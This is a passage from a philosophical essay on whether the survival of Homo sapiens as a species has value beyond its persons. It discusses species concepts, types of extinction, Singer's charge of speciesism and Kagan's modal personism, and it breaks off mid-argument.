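# Does it matter that the species is ours? Belonging to Homo sapiens and the badness of human extinction

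## The question and the terms it needs

Human extinction is the end of *Homo sapiens*, the biological species all living humans belong to. For most of Western history, hardly anyone thought it could happen. Educated people believed in a Great Chain of Being, a complete and permanent hierarchy of creatures from which no species could disappear, and Christians expected believers to have eternal life after the world ended. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, dates the collapse of belief in the Great Chain to the early 1800s, when the naturalist Georges Cuvier and others discredited it. Philosophers only began to systematically explore a range of views on the ethics of human extinction around 2015.

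Most work on the badness of human extinction concerns people: the billions who would die in a catastrophe, and the far larger number who might otherwise have lived later. But many people also regret the loss of the dodo, a species whose members were not persons. Human extinction would be the loss of a species too, and we can ask whether that adds anything to the loss of the people.

A *person* here is a being, of any species, that is rational and aware of itself as existing over time. An alien who remembers last year and plans for the next is a person, but a human embryo is not. If only persons matter, the end of *Homo sapiens* could in principle be no loss, provided that humans have *successors*, meaning non-human persons who exist after humans and carry on in their place. If the species matters too, something would be missing however well the successors lived.

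### What a species is

Biologists do not agree on what a species is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts over twenty prominent definitions in the scientific literature. Two families of definition matter for the cases to come.

Most people learn at school that a species is a group of populations whose members can breed with one another and have fertile young. Horses and donkeys belong to separate species because their offspring, mules, are almost always sterile. This definition works well for animals alive at the same time, but badly for animals that lived a million years apart, and not at all for bacteria, which do not mate. It also leaves the boundary of our own species unclear, since the ancestors of many living people had children with Neanderthals, whom many anthropologists still class as a separate species.

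The other family defines a species by descent. A species is a *lineage*, a chain of populations each descended from the one before. It begins when it splits off from an older lineage, and it ends when it dies out or, on some versions, when it later splits.

Both definitions put every living human in the same species. They come apart over imagined creatures. Suppose engineers on a distant planet, who had never heard of Earth, built animals that happened to be able to have children with humans. The animals would pass the interbreeding test and fail the lineage test, because they share no ancestor with anyone here. (Philosophers also dispute whether a species is a kind, like gold, or a single scattered individual, which becomes pressing if someone recreates humans from a stored genome.)

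In scientific use, the word "human" covers the whole genus *Homo*, including *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*, as the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’*. She reserves it for *Homo sapiens* because the other species are long extinct. The cases do not depend on the broader sense.

### Two questions that look like one

The individual question is whether belonging to *Homo sapiens* makes an individual count for more. It is about *moral status*, which is how much a being's interests count for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives an example: an animal has moral status if there is some reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. *Speciesism* is giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word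 in 1970. As a plain description, it leaves open whether the practice is wrong.

The species question is whether the existence of our species itself is valuable. It is about *final value*, the value a thing has for its own sake rather than for its usefulness. Someone who wants the Great Sphinx of Giza to keep standing, even if no tourist or scholar ever gets use from it again, treats it as having final value.

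A person can say yes to either question and no to the other. A surgeon with a single dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human and an equally rational alien, might give it to the human because he is human. The same surgeon might see nothing to regret in a future where everyone freely decides not to have children and the last humans die old and content. The second view has defenders, including Mantella (2026), who holds in *La dictadura del futuro* that events are good or bad only insofar as they affect someone, so the existence of the species can have value only through what it does for actual people.

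Her colleague would toss a coin between the two patients, since each is a person with as much to lose as the other. He still thinks the world would be poorer without humans, much as it would be poorer without tigers, though he doesn't think a tiger's pain counts for more than a dog's.

One can argue from the individual question to the species question, but the argument needs an extra premise. Suppose that a human life counts for more than an equally good alien life, and that additional lives make the world better in proportion to how much they count. Then a world of ten billion humans is better than a world of ten billion equally happy aliens. But the extra value comes from the individual humans, not from the species as such. Anyone who thinks that nobody is worse off for never having existed can also reject the premise about additional lives, in which case the higher status of humans gives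 no reason to create more of them.

The species question is also harder because a value may give reasons to everyone or only to some. *Impersonal value* gives every reasoner, human or not, the same reason to care. If pain is impersonally bad, an alien has as much reason as a human bystander to want a crying child's pain to stop. A *partial reason* is one that someone has because of their own tie to a person or thing, such as a father's reason to pull his own daughter out of a river before a stranger's daughter. Humans might have strong partial reasons to want their species to last while the alien had none. Finneron-Burns takes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams a similar distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us.

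Some philosophers appear to think it matters that the species is ours. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, reports that several theorists ground the reasons to prevent extinction partly in the existence of humanity itself, in addition to the welfare of future lives. Johann Frick ascribes final value to humanity, but the features that make it special for him, as Finneron-Burns quotes them, are complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, music, scientific knowledge and a sense of history. A rational alien could have all of these. So someone could share Frick's admiration for humanity and still think that what deserves it is a way of being a person that, as far as we know, only *Homo sapiens* happens to have achieved.

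Frick also observes that one can cherish something without wanting more instances of it, so valuing humanity need not mean wanting a larger population. Finneron-Burns agrees that this is true of the Sphinx, but thinks humanity is more like a forest. Someone who loves a forest doesn't have to plant a second one, but does have to replace the trees as they die. Likewise, anyone who wants the species to continue needs some new humans, though how many is unclear.

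### Four futures

Belonging to *Homo sapiens* and being a person are hard to separate in practice, because ours is the only known species whose members are persons beyond dispute. We can separate them by imagining futures in which one exists without the other.

| | Persons exist | No persons exist |
|---|---|---|
| ***Homo sapiens* exists** | **Both.** The ordinary human future. Perhaps also the world after someone recreates humans from a stored genome. | **Only the species.** Humans who have lost the power to reason. |
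| ***Homo sapiens* is gone** | **Only persons.** Benevolent aliens who have removed us; descendants who belong to another species; artificial persons in place of humans. | **Neither.** The species dies out and no successors follow. The stored genome waits here until someone uses it. |

Three of the eight cases have no cell. Two of them, the brain-damaged infant and the human who could have been a person, belong to the individual question, and the species continues whatever we decide about them. The third, the endangered species, is a real case of a kind whose members are not persons. It tests whether any species can have final value when the person judging does not belong to it.

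Comparing "both" with "only persons" isolates what the species adds. The two futures have the same number of persons, who live equally long and equally well and discover and create the same things. Only their species differs. The species adds nothing if the two futures are equally good. If the future with humans is better, the difference must come from the species or from somebody's tie to it.

Actual proposals seldom change only the species. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, argues for engineering human extinction so that artificial beings with better lives can have the resources. A reader might accept that Shiller's future would be better overall and still count the end of the species as a loss, which the better lives outweigh. Deaths also confuse the comparison, because it would be terrible if aliens killed everybody, whatever one thinks about species. Torres separates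 Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows it, and the comparison concerns the state. The comparison is clearest if the last humans die of old age when their successors already exist.

A comparison along the right-hand column, between "only the species" and "neither", measures the worth of the species when there are no persons at all. The two measurements need not agree. Write V for the value of a future. If the species and the persons each make a separate contribution, and the contributions simply add up, then

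V(both) − V(only persons) = V(only the species) − V(neither).

The equation fails if the worth of the species depends on what its members can do. Frick suggests something similar when he writes that the value of humanity gives a reason to see it survive in a flourishing state, but no reason to have it grimly soldier on. On such a view, the species might add a great deal of value to a world of thinking humans but none to a world of unthinking ones. So a judgment about unthinking humans cannot by itself settle whether the species matters.

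### Ways for a species to end

The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, defines a species as extinct when all its individuals have died. This leaves open who, if anyone, comes afterwards. In *Human Extinction* (2024), a history of ideas on the subject, Torres distinguishes at least six types of extinction, which differ mainly in what follows the species.

In a 2021 comment under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post announcing a survey of philosophers, Torres defined *terminal extinction* by three conditions: the population dwindles to zero, it stays at zero forever, and it leaves no successors. Torres later changed the definition. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), terminal extinction requires only that the species disappear forever, and *final extinction* adds the absence of successors. This report uses "terminal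 extinction" in the 2021 sense because it matches the "neither" cell of the table.

The distinction separates people who might look like allies because they all want *Homo sapiens* to disappear. Torres's article *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, in Truthdig, compares the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement with Shiller. The movement wants people to die out for the sake of the natural world, and it wants no intelligent successors because they might go on destroying nature. Shiller wants humans to make way for successors.

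*Phyletic extinction* happens when a species evolves into a new one. Nobody has to die young. Parents go on raising children, and after enough generations the people alive are no longer *Homo sapiens*. This meets the biodiversity glossary's condition for extinction, because every member of the old species has died, but no generation has seen a catastrophe.

Replacement by successors differs in that the newcomers exist alongside the species before it ends. Torres's 2023 article describes two versions. In one, genetic engineering produces a new species of posthumans within a generation or two, and the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* later die out. This resembles phyletic extinction because the posthumans descend from humans, but the new species branches off from the old one instead of the whole species changing. In the other, computer scientists build a population of intelligent machines,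 which do not descend from humans, and humans dwindle until none are left.

Torres also describes *normative extinction*, in which something comes after humans but lacks a feature it ought to have. The standard example is a race of machines that behave intelligently but have no conscious experience. Torres counts these machines as successors because the term covers anything that comes after humans. If successors must instead be persons, aware of themselves over time, the machines do not qualify, and a world containing only them falls into the "neither" cell.

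Mantella, drawing on Torres's book, uses the term more broadly, for the loss of whatever properties one thinks important. He concludes that the species could end without normative extinction, and vice versa. His example of normative extinction without the end of the species is *Planet of the Apes* (1968), where *Homo sapiens* survives but, in his view, humanity is lost.

### The shifting meaning of "humanity"

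That last remark makes sense only if "humanity" means something other than the species, as it does in much of the literature. Nick Bostrom, whose work shaped the study of existential risk, defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life" and says he does not mean the species *Homo sapiens*. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future, speaks of humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. If humans give rise to new kinds of moral agents, Ord wants "humanity" to include them.

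These definitions extend "humanity" beyond our species in different ways. If octopuses evolved the ability to do philosophy ten million years after the last human died, Bostrom's definition would include them because they would be intelligent life from Earth. Ord's would exclude them because humans would not have given rise to them. A brilliant machine with no grasp of right and wrong might also meet Bostrom's definition, but not Ord's. Both definitions exclude aliens, however wise and benevolent, so both still seem to treat origins as important. That is a little odd if the point of widening the word was to look past biology to what matters.

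Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), by contrast, define human extinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*, even if they have successors. For Finneron-Burns, humanity's survival requires human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. Humanity can therefore end while humans live on, as in her scenario of a virus that destroys the ability to reason. As Torres warns, two people who both oppose "human extinction" may want incompatible things. One may want to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other to replace it.

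None of these definitions can answer the species question. If "humanity" includes successors, a future with only successors in it contains no human extinction by definition, but one can still ask whether the end of *Homo sapiens* was a loss. Bostrom goes beyond definition and holds that there is no reason to think the biological concept of a species picks out what we have reason to value. He adds that a change which left our descendants unable to interbreed with present-day humans need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. Mantella goes further, with a personal hunch that we would gladly let our biological inheritance die out if we kept the ability to feel, think, speak and judge. Finneron-Burns suspects that many people instead want intelligence, culture and flourishing to continue in human bodies, and she adds that anyone who wants this needs to explain why the bodies matter.

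## A brain-damaged infant and a laboratory animal: Singer's charge

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer has argued since the 1970s that having a human body makes no difference to how much a being's pain matters. His test case is a reply to defenders of animal experiments, who used to ask their opponents whether they would let thousands die when an experiment on one animal could save them. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1974) asks in return whether the experimenter would be willing to use an orphaned baby if nothing else would save those lives.

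Singer makes the infant an orphan to keep parents' feelings out of the case. An experimenter might answer that the infant, unlike a monkey, will grow into something more. Singer thinks anyone who relies on this potential must also oppose abortion, and perhaps even contraception, since an egg and a sperm together have the same potential. He adds that the answer gives no reason to spare a human with severe and irreversible brain damage. If the orphan has such damage, and will never be more aware, more self-directing or more sensitive to pain than the monkey, Singer thinks an experimenter who would still use only the monkey shows a bias toward his own species.

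Singer wants the experimenter to become consistent by treating the monkey better, not by treating the infant worse. He thinks that without the bias, researchers would perform only a tiny fraction of the experiments they perform on animals.

### The steps of the argument

1. Every being's interests deserve the same consideration as the like interests of any other being.
2. A being has interests if it can suffer or enjoy things, and many animals can.
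3. So anyone who gives every human's interests more weight than any animal's needs to find a morally relevant trait that all humans have and no animals have.
4. There is no such trait. Some humans lack the more demanding ones, such as the ability to reason, and many animals have the less demanding ones, such as the ability to feel pain.
5. That leaves membership of the species, which is no more relevant to the weight of an interest than race or sex.
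6. So it is wrong to count the infant's pain for more than the monkey's equal pain because the infant is human, and wrong for the same reason as racism and sexism.

Singer defends the first step, the principle of equal consideration of interests, by arguing that human equality is a rule about how to treat people. He finds the rule in a formula of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham: "Each to count for one and none for more than one." Equality can't mean that all humans have equal abilities, he argues, because humans differ in intelligence, kindness and even the capacity to feel pain. It also can't rest on the claim that no race or sex is more able than another on average. That claim gives no argument against someone who ignores race and ranks people with an IQ above 100 over everyone else, and it would make the case against racism depend on future research into the causes of average differences.

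Equal consideration does not always lead to equal treatment. A pig cannot vote, so there is no point in giving it the right to. But a pig can be in pain, and its pain counts as much as a similar pain in a human. Equal consideration applies only to beings that can suffer. Kicking a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, because a stone cannot suffer and so has none, but a mouse has an interest in not being tormented.

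Philosophers call the third and fourth steps the argument from marginal cases, after the humans who fall at or below the margin of whatever ability people cite. Bauer and Svolba observe in *Justice at the Margins* that people generally justify the special status of humans by citing our rationality, which the brain-damaged infant lacks. Others appeal to the intrinsic dignity of every human being. Singer replies that one can still ask what gives dignity to every human and to no chimpanzee.

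The comparison with racism is older than Singer's essay. Ryder modeled the word "speciesism" on "racism" and first used it in a leaflet he had privately printed in Oxford to oppose animal experiments. *An End to Speciesism*, a page by the animal rights group PETA, quotes his premise that, since Darwin, scientists have agreed there is no "magical" essential difference between humans and other animals. Ryder shared the idea with Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* (1975) made the word famous.

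François Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, agrees with Singer's conclusion but thinks the first step begs the question. He builds on an objection by Shelly Kagan, to which Singer has replied. Speciesists by definition give unequal weight to equal interests, so they already reject the principle of equal consideration. Singer hopes to persuade them by starting from something they accept, the equality of all humans. But a rule of equal consideration for *human* interests would explain human equality just as well, and it would not cover the monkey.

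Jaquet proposes instead that equal interests deserve equal consideration when the beings who have them differ only in merely biological ways, meaning ways that entail nothing about their minds. Skin color and sex are such differences, and so is species, since knowing that a being belongs to *Homo sapiens* does not tell you whether it can think. He borrows an example that the philosopher James Rachels took from a science fiction story, in which a teacher from Mars has the same intelligence, sensitivity and cares as any human but a different kind of body, and his pupils on Earth abuse him for it. Someone can accept Jaquet's premise without first giving up speciesism, because they can still claim that being human is more than a matter of biology. That makes his version the stronger one, and the main replies to Singer can all be read as attempts to say what else being human involves.

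### Pain and killing

Most of Singer's examples are about suffering. He explains in a note that killing is a less clear test of speciesism, because part of what is wrong with killing a human may be that most humans are conscious of existing over time and have desires and purposes for the future. A woman who dies at thirty may leave a half-finished degree and a child she meant to see grow up, while a mouse, as far as anyone knows, has no plans to lose. But if the woman and the mouse have equally bad burns, her plans do not make her pain count for more.

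So personhood matters to killing because it affects what the victim loses by dying. Singer attributes this view to the philosopher Michael Tooley, and says that anyone who holds it must also accept, as Tooley does, that killing an infant or a human with severe mental disabilities is not wrong in itself. They must also accept that it is less serious than killing certain higher mammals that probably have a sense of their own existence over time. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the view, but they can't appeal to personhood to explain why killing the infant is wrong, since the infant is not a person.

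Simon Cushing (2003) reports in *Against "Humanism"* that Jenny Teichmann, one of Singer's critics, treats him as a model "personist". If personism means that persons count for more than non-persons, the label does not quite fit the view in the note. On that view, equal interests count equally, but persons have an interest in their own futures that other beings lack.

### Abilities, kinds and ties

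Bonnie Steinbock replied to Singer in 1978 that we treat animals differently because they differ from us "in ways that could be morally relevant" (quoted in Cushing), not because they have fur and feathers. Her examples include moral autonomy, the capacity to reciprocate and the desire for self-respect.

These are real differences between a monkey and a typical adult, but they do not separate the monkey from the infant, who has no more moral autonomy than the monkey does. Cushing grants that species can be a useful sign of such abilities, but it is misleading in the infant's case. It's also unclear what the abilities are relevant to. If a being cannot keep a promise, that is a reason not to ask it for one, but it does not make the being's burns hurt less. In an interview, Singer and Kozhevnikova (2022) discuss the blunter claim that animals have no moral status because morality does not guide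 them. Singer calls this "a really bad argument", because it would permit us to treat human infants as we now treat animals.

Carl Cohen, who defended the use of animals in medical research, argued in 1986 that humans whose disabilities prevent them from acting morally still belong to the moral community, because "the issue is one of kind". He held that rational moral agency is natural to humans as a kind, and that every human belongs to that kind, including those who, like Singer's infant, never reason. Singer had already attacked an earlier version of this argument, Stanley Benn's appeal to what is normal for humans.

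In *Our Fellow Creatures*, Jeff McMahan (2005) quotes Cohen and illustrates the reasoning with infants born without cerebral hemispheres. According to this reasoning, humans have cerebral hemispheres by nature, so having them is part of even these infants' nature, and their moral status follows from that nature. McMahan replies that a feature some members of a kind can lack is not part of what defines the kind. Reasoning is typical of humans, but a feature that is typical of a group is not thereby part of the nature of a member who lacks it.

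McMahan also thinks that the argument appeals to people because it raises the status of members who fall short of what is typical of their kind. To test it, he imagines a case where it would lower someone's status. Suppose that every human is born with original sin and deserves hell unless saved by Jesus, but God inexplicably created one woman without it, and she has never heard of Jesus. If her treatment depends on what is typical of her kind, she deserves hell too. Most people would expect a just God to consider whether she is actually sinful. Similarly, if a rare mutation made a monkey self-conscious and autonomous, McMahan expects that most people would grant it a higher status than other monkeys.

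It may still be sensible for the law to group by species. *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach* (2026) proposes that animals should receive legal rights based on their species rather than their individual capacities, and objects that theories based on sentience leave some humans unprotected. Jaquet usefully compares species with age. Voting laws use physical age because it is a good guide to mental age, and nobody infers that a voter's interests matter more when she turns eighteen. A law that protects every human could be sensible in the same way, even if species makes no difference to moral status.

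If Cohen is right, though, the infant counts for more than the monkey because the infant belongs to a kind whose members normally reason. Rational aliens would also belong to such a kind, and so would any later species of persons on Earth. His argument would therefore justify protecting humans who are not persons, but not preferring *Homo sapiens* to rational successors.

Someone who wants to favor our species over other persons needs a different argument, one about our ties to one another. Perhaps humans have reason to be partial to humans, as a mother has reason to be partial to her own child. Steinbock defends special care for members of our species as an expression of sympathy and protectiveness, and adds that disabled humans cannot survive without our help, whereas animals "manage very well". That is true of wild animals, but a caged laboratory monkey depends on people for food. Cushing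 objects that if this special care is a kindness beyond what we owe, withdrawing it wrongs nobody, so it protects the infant poorly.

McMahan accepts that some relationships give people reasons to favor each other. He asks us to imagine visiting Martians who are moral agents. If Cohen's argument worked, the Martians would have to respect the brain-damaged infant as they would any other human. But if the infant's claim rests on a tie among humans, the Martians don't share that tie. They would have only an indirect reason to be gentle with the infant, out of respect for the humans who care about it, much as they ought to be gentle with someone's dog.

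McMahan also doubts that there is any such tie. He compares sharing a species with other relationships. Parenthood is clearly significant, belonging to the animal kingdom together clearly isn't, and most people now regard loyalty to one's own race as pernicious. Sharing a species isn't close or personal, like being someone's mother, and it doesn't rest on shared values, since the infant can't hold any. It rests only on ancestry, genes or the ability to interbreed, which makes it resemble sharing a race. Jaquet adds the case of a parent with one biological and one adopted child. It would be wrong to give the biological child's interests more weight because of shared genes, which suggests that biology isn't what makes parenthood matter.

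A weaker defense grants that shared species membership has no importance of its own but holds that loyalty to our species does good, because it leads people to look after the most vulnerable humans. McMahan thinks the harm this loyalty does to animals outweighs that good. Few humans are so severely impaired that their protection depends on it, and a great many animals suffer because people treat them as mere means.

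Others describe the tie as a shared human life. The philosopher Stephen Mulhall says we care for severely disabled people because their condition results from misfortunes that could have happened to any of us. Steinbock similarly says that one can imagine having been born disabled, but not having been born a monkey. McMahan replies with the example of people in a remote tribe who suffer from an inherited disease. He could never have had it, because he could not have been born to different parents. If their claim on him depended on whether he could imagine himself in their place, it would be weaker than the claim of neighbors with lesser troubles, which he finds unacceptable. And if taking part in a shared life is what matters, a guide dog does so more than some humans do.

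Kumar, in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human*, argues that there are more plausible ways of making species relevant to killing than McMahan allows. McMahan's comparison with race is strong against anyone who bases the tie among humans on biology alone, but it has less force against someone who bases it on a shared history. Humans can share a history with some of the dead and the unborn, but then they can also share one with non-humans they have raised.

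### What is lost if only interests count

The laboratory case concerns beings that already exist. To assess extinction, we also need to know how to count beings that might never exist, and Singer has taken a definite view on this. As Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. Extinction differs in that no one lives on after them. On one view Mogensen describes, this matters because it reduces the number of flourishing lives that will ever be lived.

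Beckstead, Singer and Wage defend a view of this sort in *Preventing Human Extinction* (2013). They think that the painful deaths of billions would be very bad, but that the absence of future generations would be by far the worst thing about extinction. To show why, they use the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago, which many scientists believe almost wiped out our ancestors. If it had, some 3,000 generations and 100 billion lives would never have followed, and the suffering of those who died in the eruption would seem trivial next to that loss. Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, so extinction now could prevent far more lives.

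This reasoning depends on the claim that existence can benefit the person who exists. Many people deny this, arguing that someone who is never born isn't there to miss anything. Beckstead and colleagues answer with the example of a woman who knows that any child she conceives in the next few months will have several painful diseases and die very young. Conceiving now would surely be bad for the child. If existence can be bad for someone but never good, then having any child risks harm to that child with no possible benefit, and having children would always seem wrong. Arthur Schopenhauer and David Benatar accept this conclusion. Beckstead and colleagues take it as a reason to allow that a good life benefits the person who lives it.

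The example does not settle the matter. One could hold that a miserable child has a complaint once born but that a happy child who was never conceived has none. One could still think that ordinary parents do nothing wrong, because the hopes of people already alive can justify the small risk of having a miserable child. On that view, a peaceful and voluntary extinction might involve no loss to anyone. Singer considered such an extinction in a newspaper column, *Should This Be the Last Generation?* (2010), and judged it wrong to choose a universe without sentient beings.

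A universe can contain sentient beings without containing humans. Beckstead and colleagues write about "our species" and about generations of human beings, but the goods they list are rich and fulfilling lives, moral and intellectual progress, and knowledge beyond our imagination. Nonhuman successors could have all of these. If they lived as long and as well as humans would have, and in the same numbers, equal consideration would give no reason to regret the change of species. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws this conclusion about machines, arguing that consistent utilitarians who care about the long term will not favor a human future over an AI one for its own sake.

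Singer's principle also means counting animals, whereas Beckstead and colleagues weigh only human lives. Singer's 1974 essay describes farms that confine animals in cramped conditions for their entire lives. If that suffering counts equally with ours, human extinction would bring a gain as well as a loss, and whether humans ought to continue depends partly on how they treat other species in the future.

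Singer also doesn't think the size of the possible loss should override everything else. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) warns that concern about extinction can make present problems seem almost insignificant and justify almost anything that improves our odds of survival. He recommends reducing the risk in ways that help people now and in the near future, such as educating them and helping them escape poverty.

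### Valuing the species without discounting anyone

The doctor described earlier would toss a coin between a dying human and a dying alien, but thinks the world would be poorer without humans. In a passage Cushing quotes, *Animal Liberation* defines speciesism as "a prejudice or attitude of bias toward the interests of one's own species". The doctor has no such bias, because he gives equal interests equal weight. He also values the existence of the human species. Similarly, someone can hope that Welsh will survive without thinking that a Welsh speaker's toothache matters more than anyone else's.

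Singer can still disagree with the doctor, but he needs the further claim that only interests have value. He holds that where there is no capacity for suffering or enjoyment "there is nothing to be taken into account". A species cannot suffer, so it has no interests of its own, and nobody can harm it as one harms a mouse. That doesn't show that only interests have value, and someone who thinks that the Sphinx is worth keeping for its own sake will deny it. Equal consideration is a rule for weighing interests against one another. It makes the species irrelevant only if nothing else has value, and the case of the infant and the monkey doesn't support that claim.

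The doctor's view could turn into speciesism when acting on it would harm others. Suppose that humans can survive only by using land that a population of aliens needs to live well, and he decides that the survival of *Homo sapiens* justifies the aliens' hardship. He may have given their interests full weight and judged that the value of the species was greater. One way to check is to ask whether he would impose the same hardship on humans to preserve the species, for instance by making them give up their own land. If he would sacrifice only the aliens, he is discounting their interests.

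The comparison with race raises a harder problem. A man could give everyone's interests equal weight but still want the white race to continue for its own sake. He would regret a future in which centuries of intermarriage had left nobody recognizably white, even if everyone in it was happy. He discounts no one's interests, so he violates neither Singer's principle nor Jaquet's replacement for it. Most of us would still think his regret is misplaced, because the difference he wants to preserve is too trivial to be worth preserving for its own sake. A critic can say the same about the difference between *Homo sapiens* and an equally thoughtful and happy successor species.

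The doctor could answer that he would regret the loss of tigers too, which clears him of bias toward his own species. But if *Homo sapiens* has value only as one species among millions, then once successors had taken over everything humans do as persons, he would have no obvious reason to regret the end of humans more than the end of tigers.

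## A human who could have been a person: Kagan's modal personism

Superman comes from Krypton, so he does not belong to *Homo sapiens*. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016), the philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines him in great pain and close to death after his enemy Lex Luthor attacks him with Kryptonite. Kagan doubts that anyone except Luthor thinks Superman's interests count for less because he isn't human. He says the same about the dying alien in the film *E.T.* In *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (2025), Jaquet quotes the passage as Kagan's support for the claim that most people are not speciesists.

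If Kagan is right, most people care about something other than species, and personhood is the obvious candidate. Personism explains why we would rescue Superman as readily as a human, and either of them before a dog. Animals still matter under personism. DeGrazia (2016) points out in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status* that Kagan thinks most of the harm we do to animals is unjustified, even though he suggests that a person's pain counts for more than equal pain in an animal.

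But personism does not cover humans who are not persons, like Singer's brain-damaged infant. Take a woman whose brain was damaged before birth, so that she never was and never can be a person. Most people think she counts for more than a dog with similar mental abilities. Kagan's explanation is that the woman *could have been* a person, if her brain had developed normally, and the dog could not. He calls her a *modal person*, because philosophers use "modal" for matters of possibility and necessity. *Modal personism* is the view that persons have the highest status and that modal persons count for more than other beings with comparable minds.

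### Is speciesism a mere prejudice?

Kagan also argues that Singer has not shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice. In a definition that Jaquet quotes, a prejudiced person relies on evidence they "wouldn't otherwise consider adequate". A manager who rejects one applicant because of a rumor, but ignores rumors about everyone else, is prejudiced. A speciesist who finds it obvious that human pain counts for more may not be prejudiced, because philosophers often treat moral intuitions as evidence.

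Kagan thinks that Singer also relies on intuition. Singer gives weight only to the interests of beings that can feel. Kagan finds it obvious that a plant has an interest in being watered, and he thinks Singer has only an intuition to support ignoring it. If Singer can rely on an intuition to leave out plants, a speciesist can ask why she can't rely on one to rank humans above dogs. DeGrazia replies that a plant's interest in water may be no more real than a car's interest in oil. He adds that a good theory of well-being could justify leaving out plants without appealing to intuitions about them.

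In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer (2016) answered that Kagan had misunderstood his argument. Singer objects that speciesists violate the principle of equal consideration, whatever the quality of their evidence.

Kagan separately objects that the principle is ambiguous, because it requires equal consideration for "like" interests. If like interests are alike in every morally relevant way, the principle leaves open whether species is morally relevant, and a speciesist can accept it. If they are interests of equal size, the principle faces Kagan's counterexample of two prisoners who are equally miserable for the same length of time, one innocent and the other serving a just sentence for a horrible crime. Many people think the innocent prisoner's pain should get more weight.

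Singer took the second reading and replied that equal consideration can justify punishment because punishment deters crime. Jaquet objects that Kagan's example is about how much the guilty man's pain counts, not whether to punish him. Jaquet is right, but the example helps the speciesist only to a limited extent. It suggests that someone's pain can count for less because of what he has done, whereas belonging to a species doesn't depend on anything one has done.

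Doran Smolkin rejects Kagan's account of prejudice in *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*. In *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, Samuel Director reports that many philosophers find Kagan's argument deeply unsatisfactory, but defends its conclusion with a different argument.

### Who is a modal person?

Under Kagan's official definition, a modal person is a being that is not a person, cannot become one, and could have been one. McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, draws attention to the second condition, which excludes potential persons such as healthy newborns. The exclusion makes some sense because Kagan needs the category for cases like the woman with brain damage, who cannot become a person. One can explain a newborn's status by saying that she will grow into one. Kagan also mentions a broader definition that includes potential persons, and says we would then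 have to ask how they compare with those who are "merely" modal persons.

Modal personhood may also come in degrees. Kagan suggests that one being might be "closer" to personhood than another and might count for more as a result. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, explains closeness in terms of possible worlds, which are ways things could have gone. The less we would have to change about the actual world to make someone a person, the closer she is. The woman is close because we would only have to remove one accident, while a dog is very far away because we would have to add a technology that nobody has invented.

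Only better possibilities count. You could easily have suffered brain damage as a baby, but Kagan does not think this lowers your status now.

It is less clear what to say about a man conceived without the genes needed to grow a brain capable of reason. Some philosophers think that our genes are essential to us, so an embryo with different genes would have become somebody else. If so, this man could never have been a person. In 2016 Kagan's intuition was that the man would then have no higher status than an animal with comparable mental capacities. But he doubted that a small genetic change would have produced a different individual. According to Lloyd, Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) leans toward rejecting the idea that our genes are essential to us, without saying why. If our genes are not essential to us, the man could have been a person.

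### Multiplying well-being by status

*How to Count Animals* also discusses a way to put status into a calculation:

value of a benefit = gain in well-being × moral status of the being that gains

The table applies this rule to three beings in equal pain. The status numbers are invented, but the woman's is closer to the alien's than to the dog's because Kagan argues that severely impaired humans are closer in status to typical humans than to animals.

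| Being | Invented status | Value of relieving 10 units of pain |
|---|---|---|
| A rational alien (a person) | 1.0 | 10 |
| A woman with brain damage from before birth (a modal person) | 0.8 | 8 |
| A dog with mental capacities similar to the woman's | 0.2 | 2 |

Higher status gives a being's interests more weight, but the interests of a being with lower status can still outweigh them. A doctor with one dose of painkiller should give it to the alien. But if the dog is in far worse pain and the dose would relieve 60 units of it, the dog should get the dose. Weighted by the dog's status of 0.2, that relief counts as 12, which is more than the alien's relief counts for.

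Someone who believes in rights can use the numbers differently. Lloyd describes a rule that forbids harming one being to benefit others unless the benefit is many times larger than the harm. The required multiple rises with the victim's status. If it is 100 for the alien, it is 80 for the woman and 20 for the dog.

Lloyd doubts one of the intuitions behind the first rule. Kagan compares a human and a mouse with equally painful toothaches, and thinks it is more important to stop the human's. Lloyd agrees, but he attributes this to the other things the human stands to lose, since it is hard to work or enjoy a friend's company with a toothache. He prefers to compare a human and a dog who each stub a toe while doing nothing in particular. The pains are equally bad, and both victims forget them immediately. Lloyd thinks these pains matter equally. When he first put the case to Kagan, Kagan agreed.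 Kagan later wrote that he was inclined to give the human's pain more weight, but that the intuition was weaker than in the toothache case.

### Newborns, fetuses and dogs

McMahan calls Kagan's arguments the best defense so far of the moral significance of belonging to our species, but he still suspects that speciesism is a mere prejudice. One of his objections is that there may be very few modal persons. He thinks each of us is essentially a conscious mind, not a human organism. If so, an organism that never becomes conscious, such as an infant born without cerebral hemispheres, could not have been one of us. McMahan says most severely impaired adults lost the physical basis for personhood before they first became conscious, so the conscious beings they are now never had a chance to be persons. This would include the woman in the table if her brain was damaged that early.

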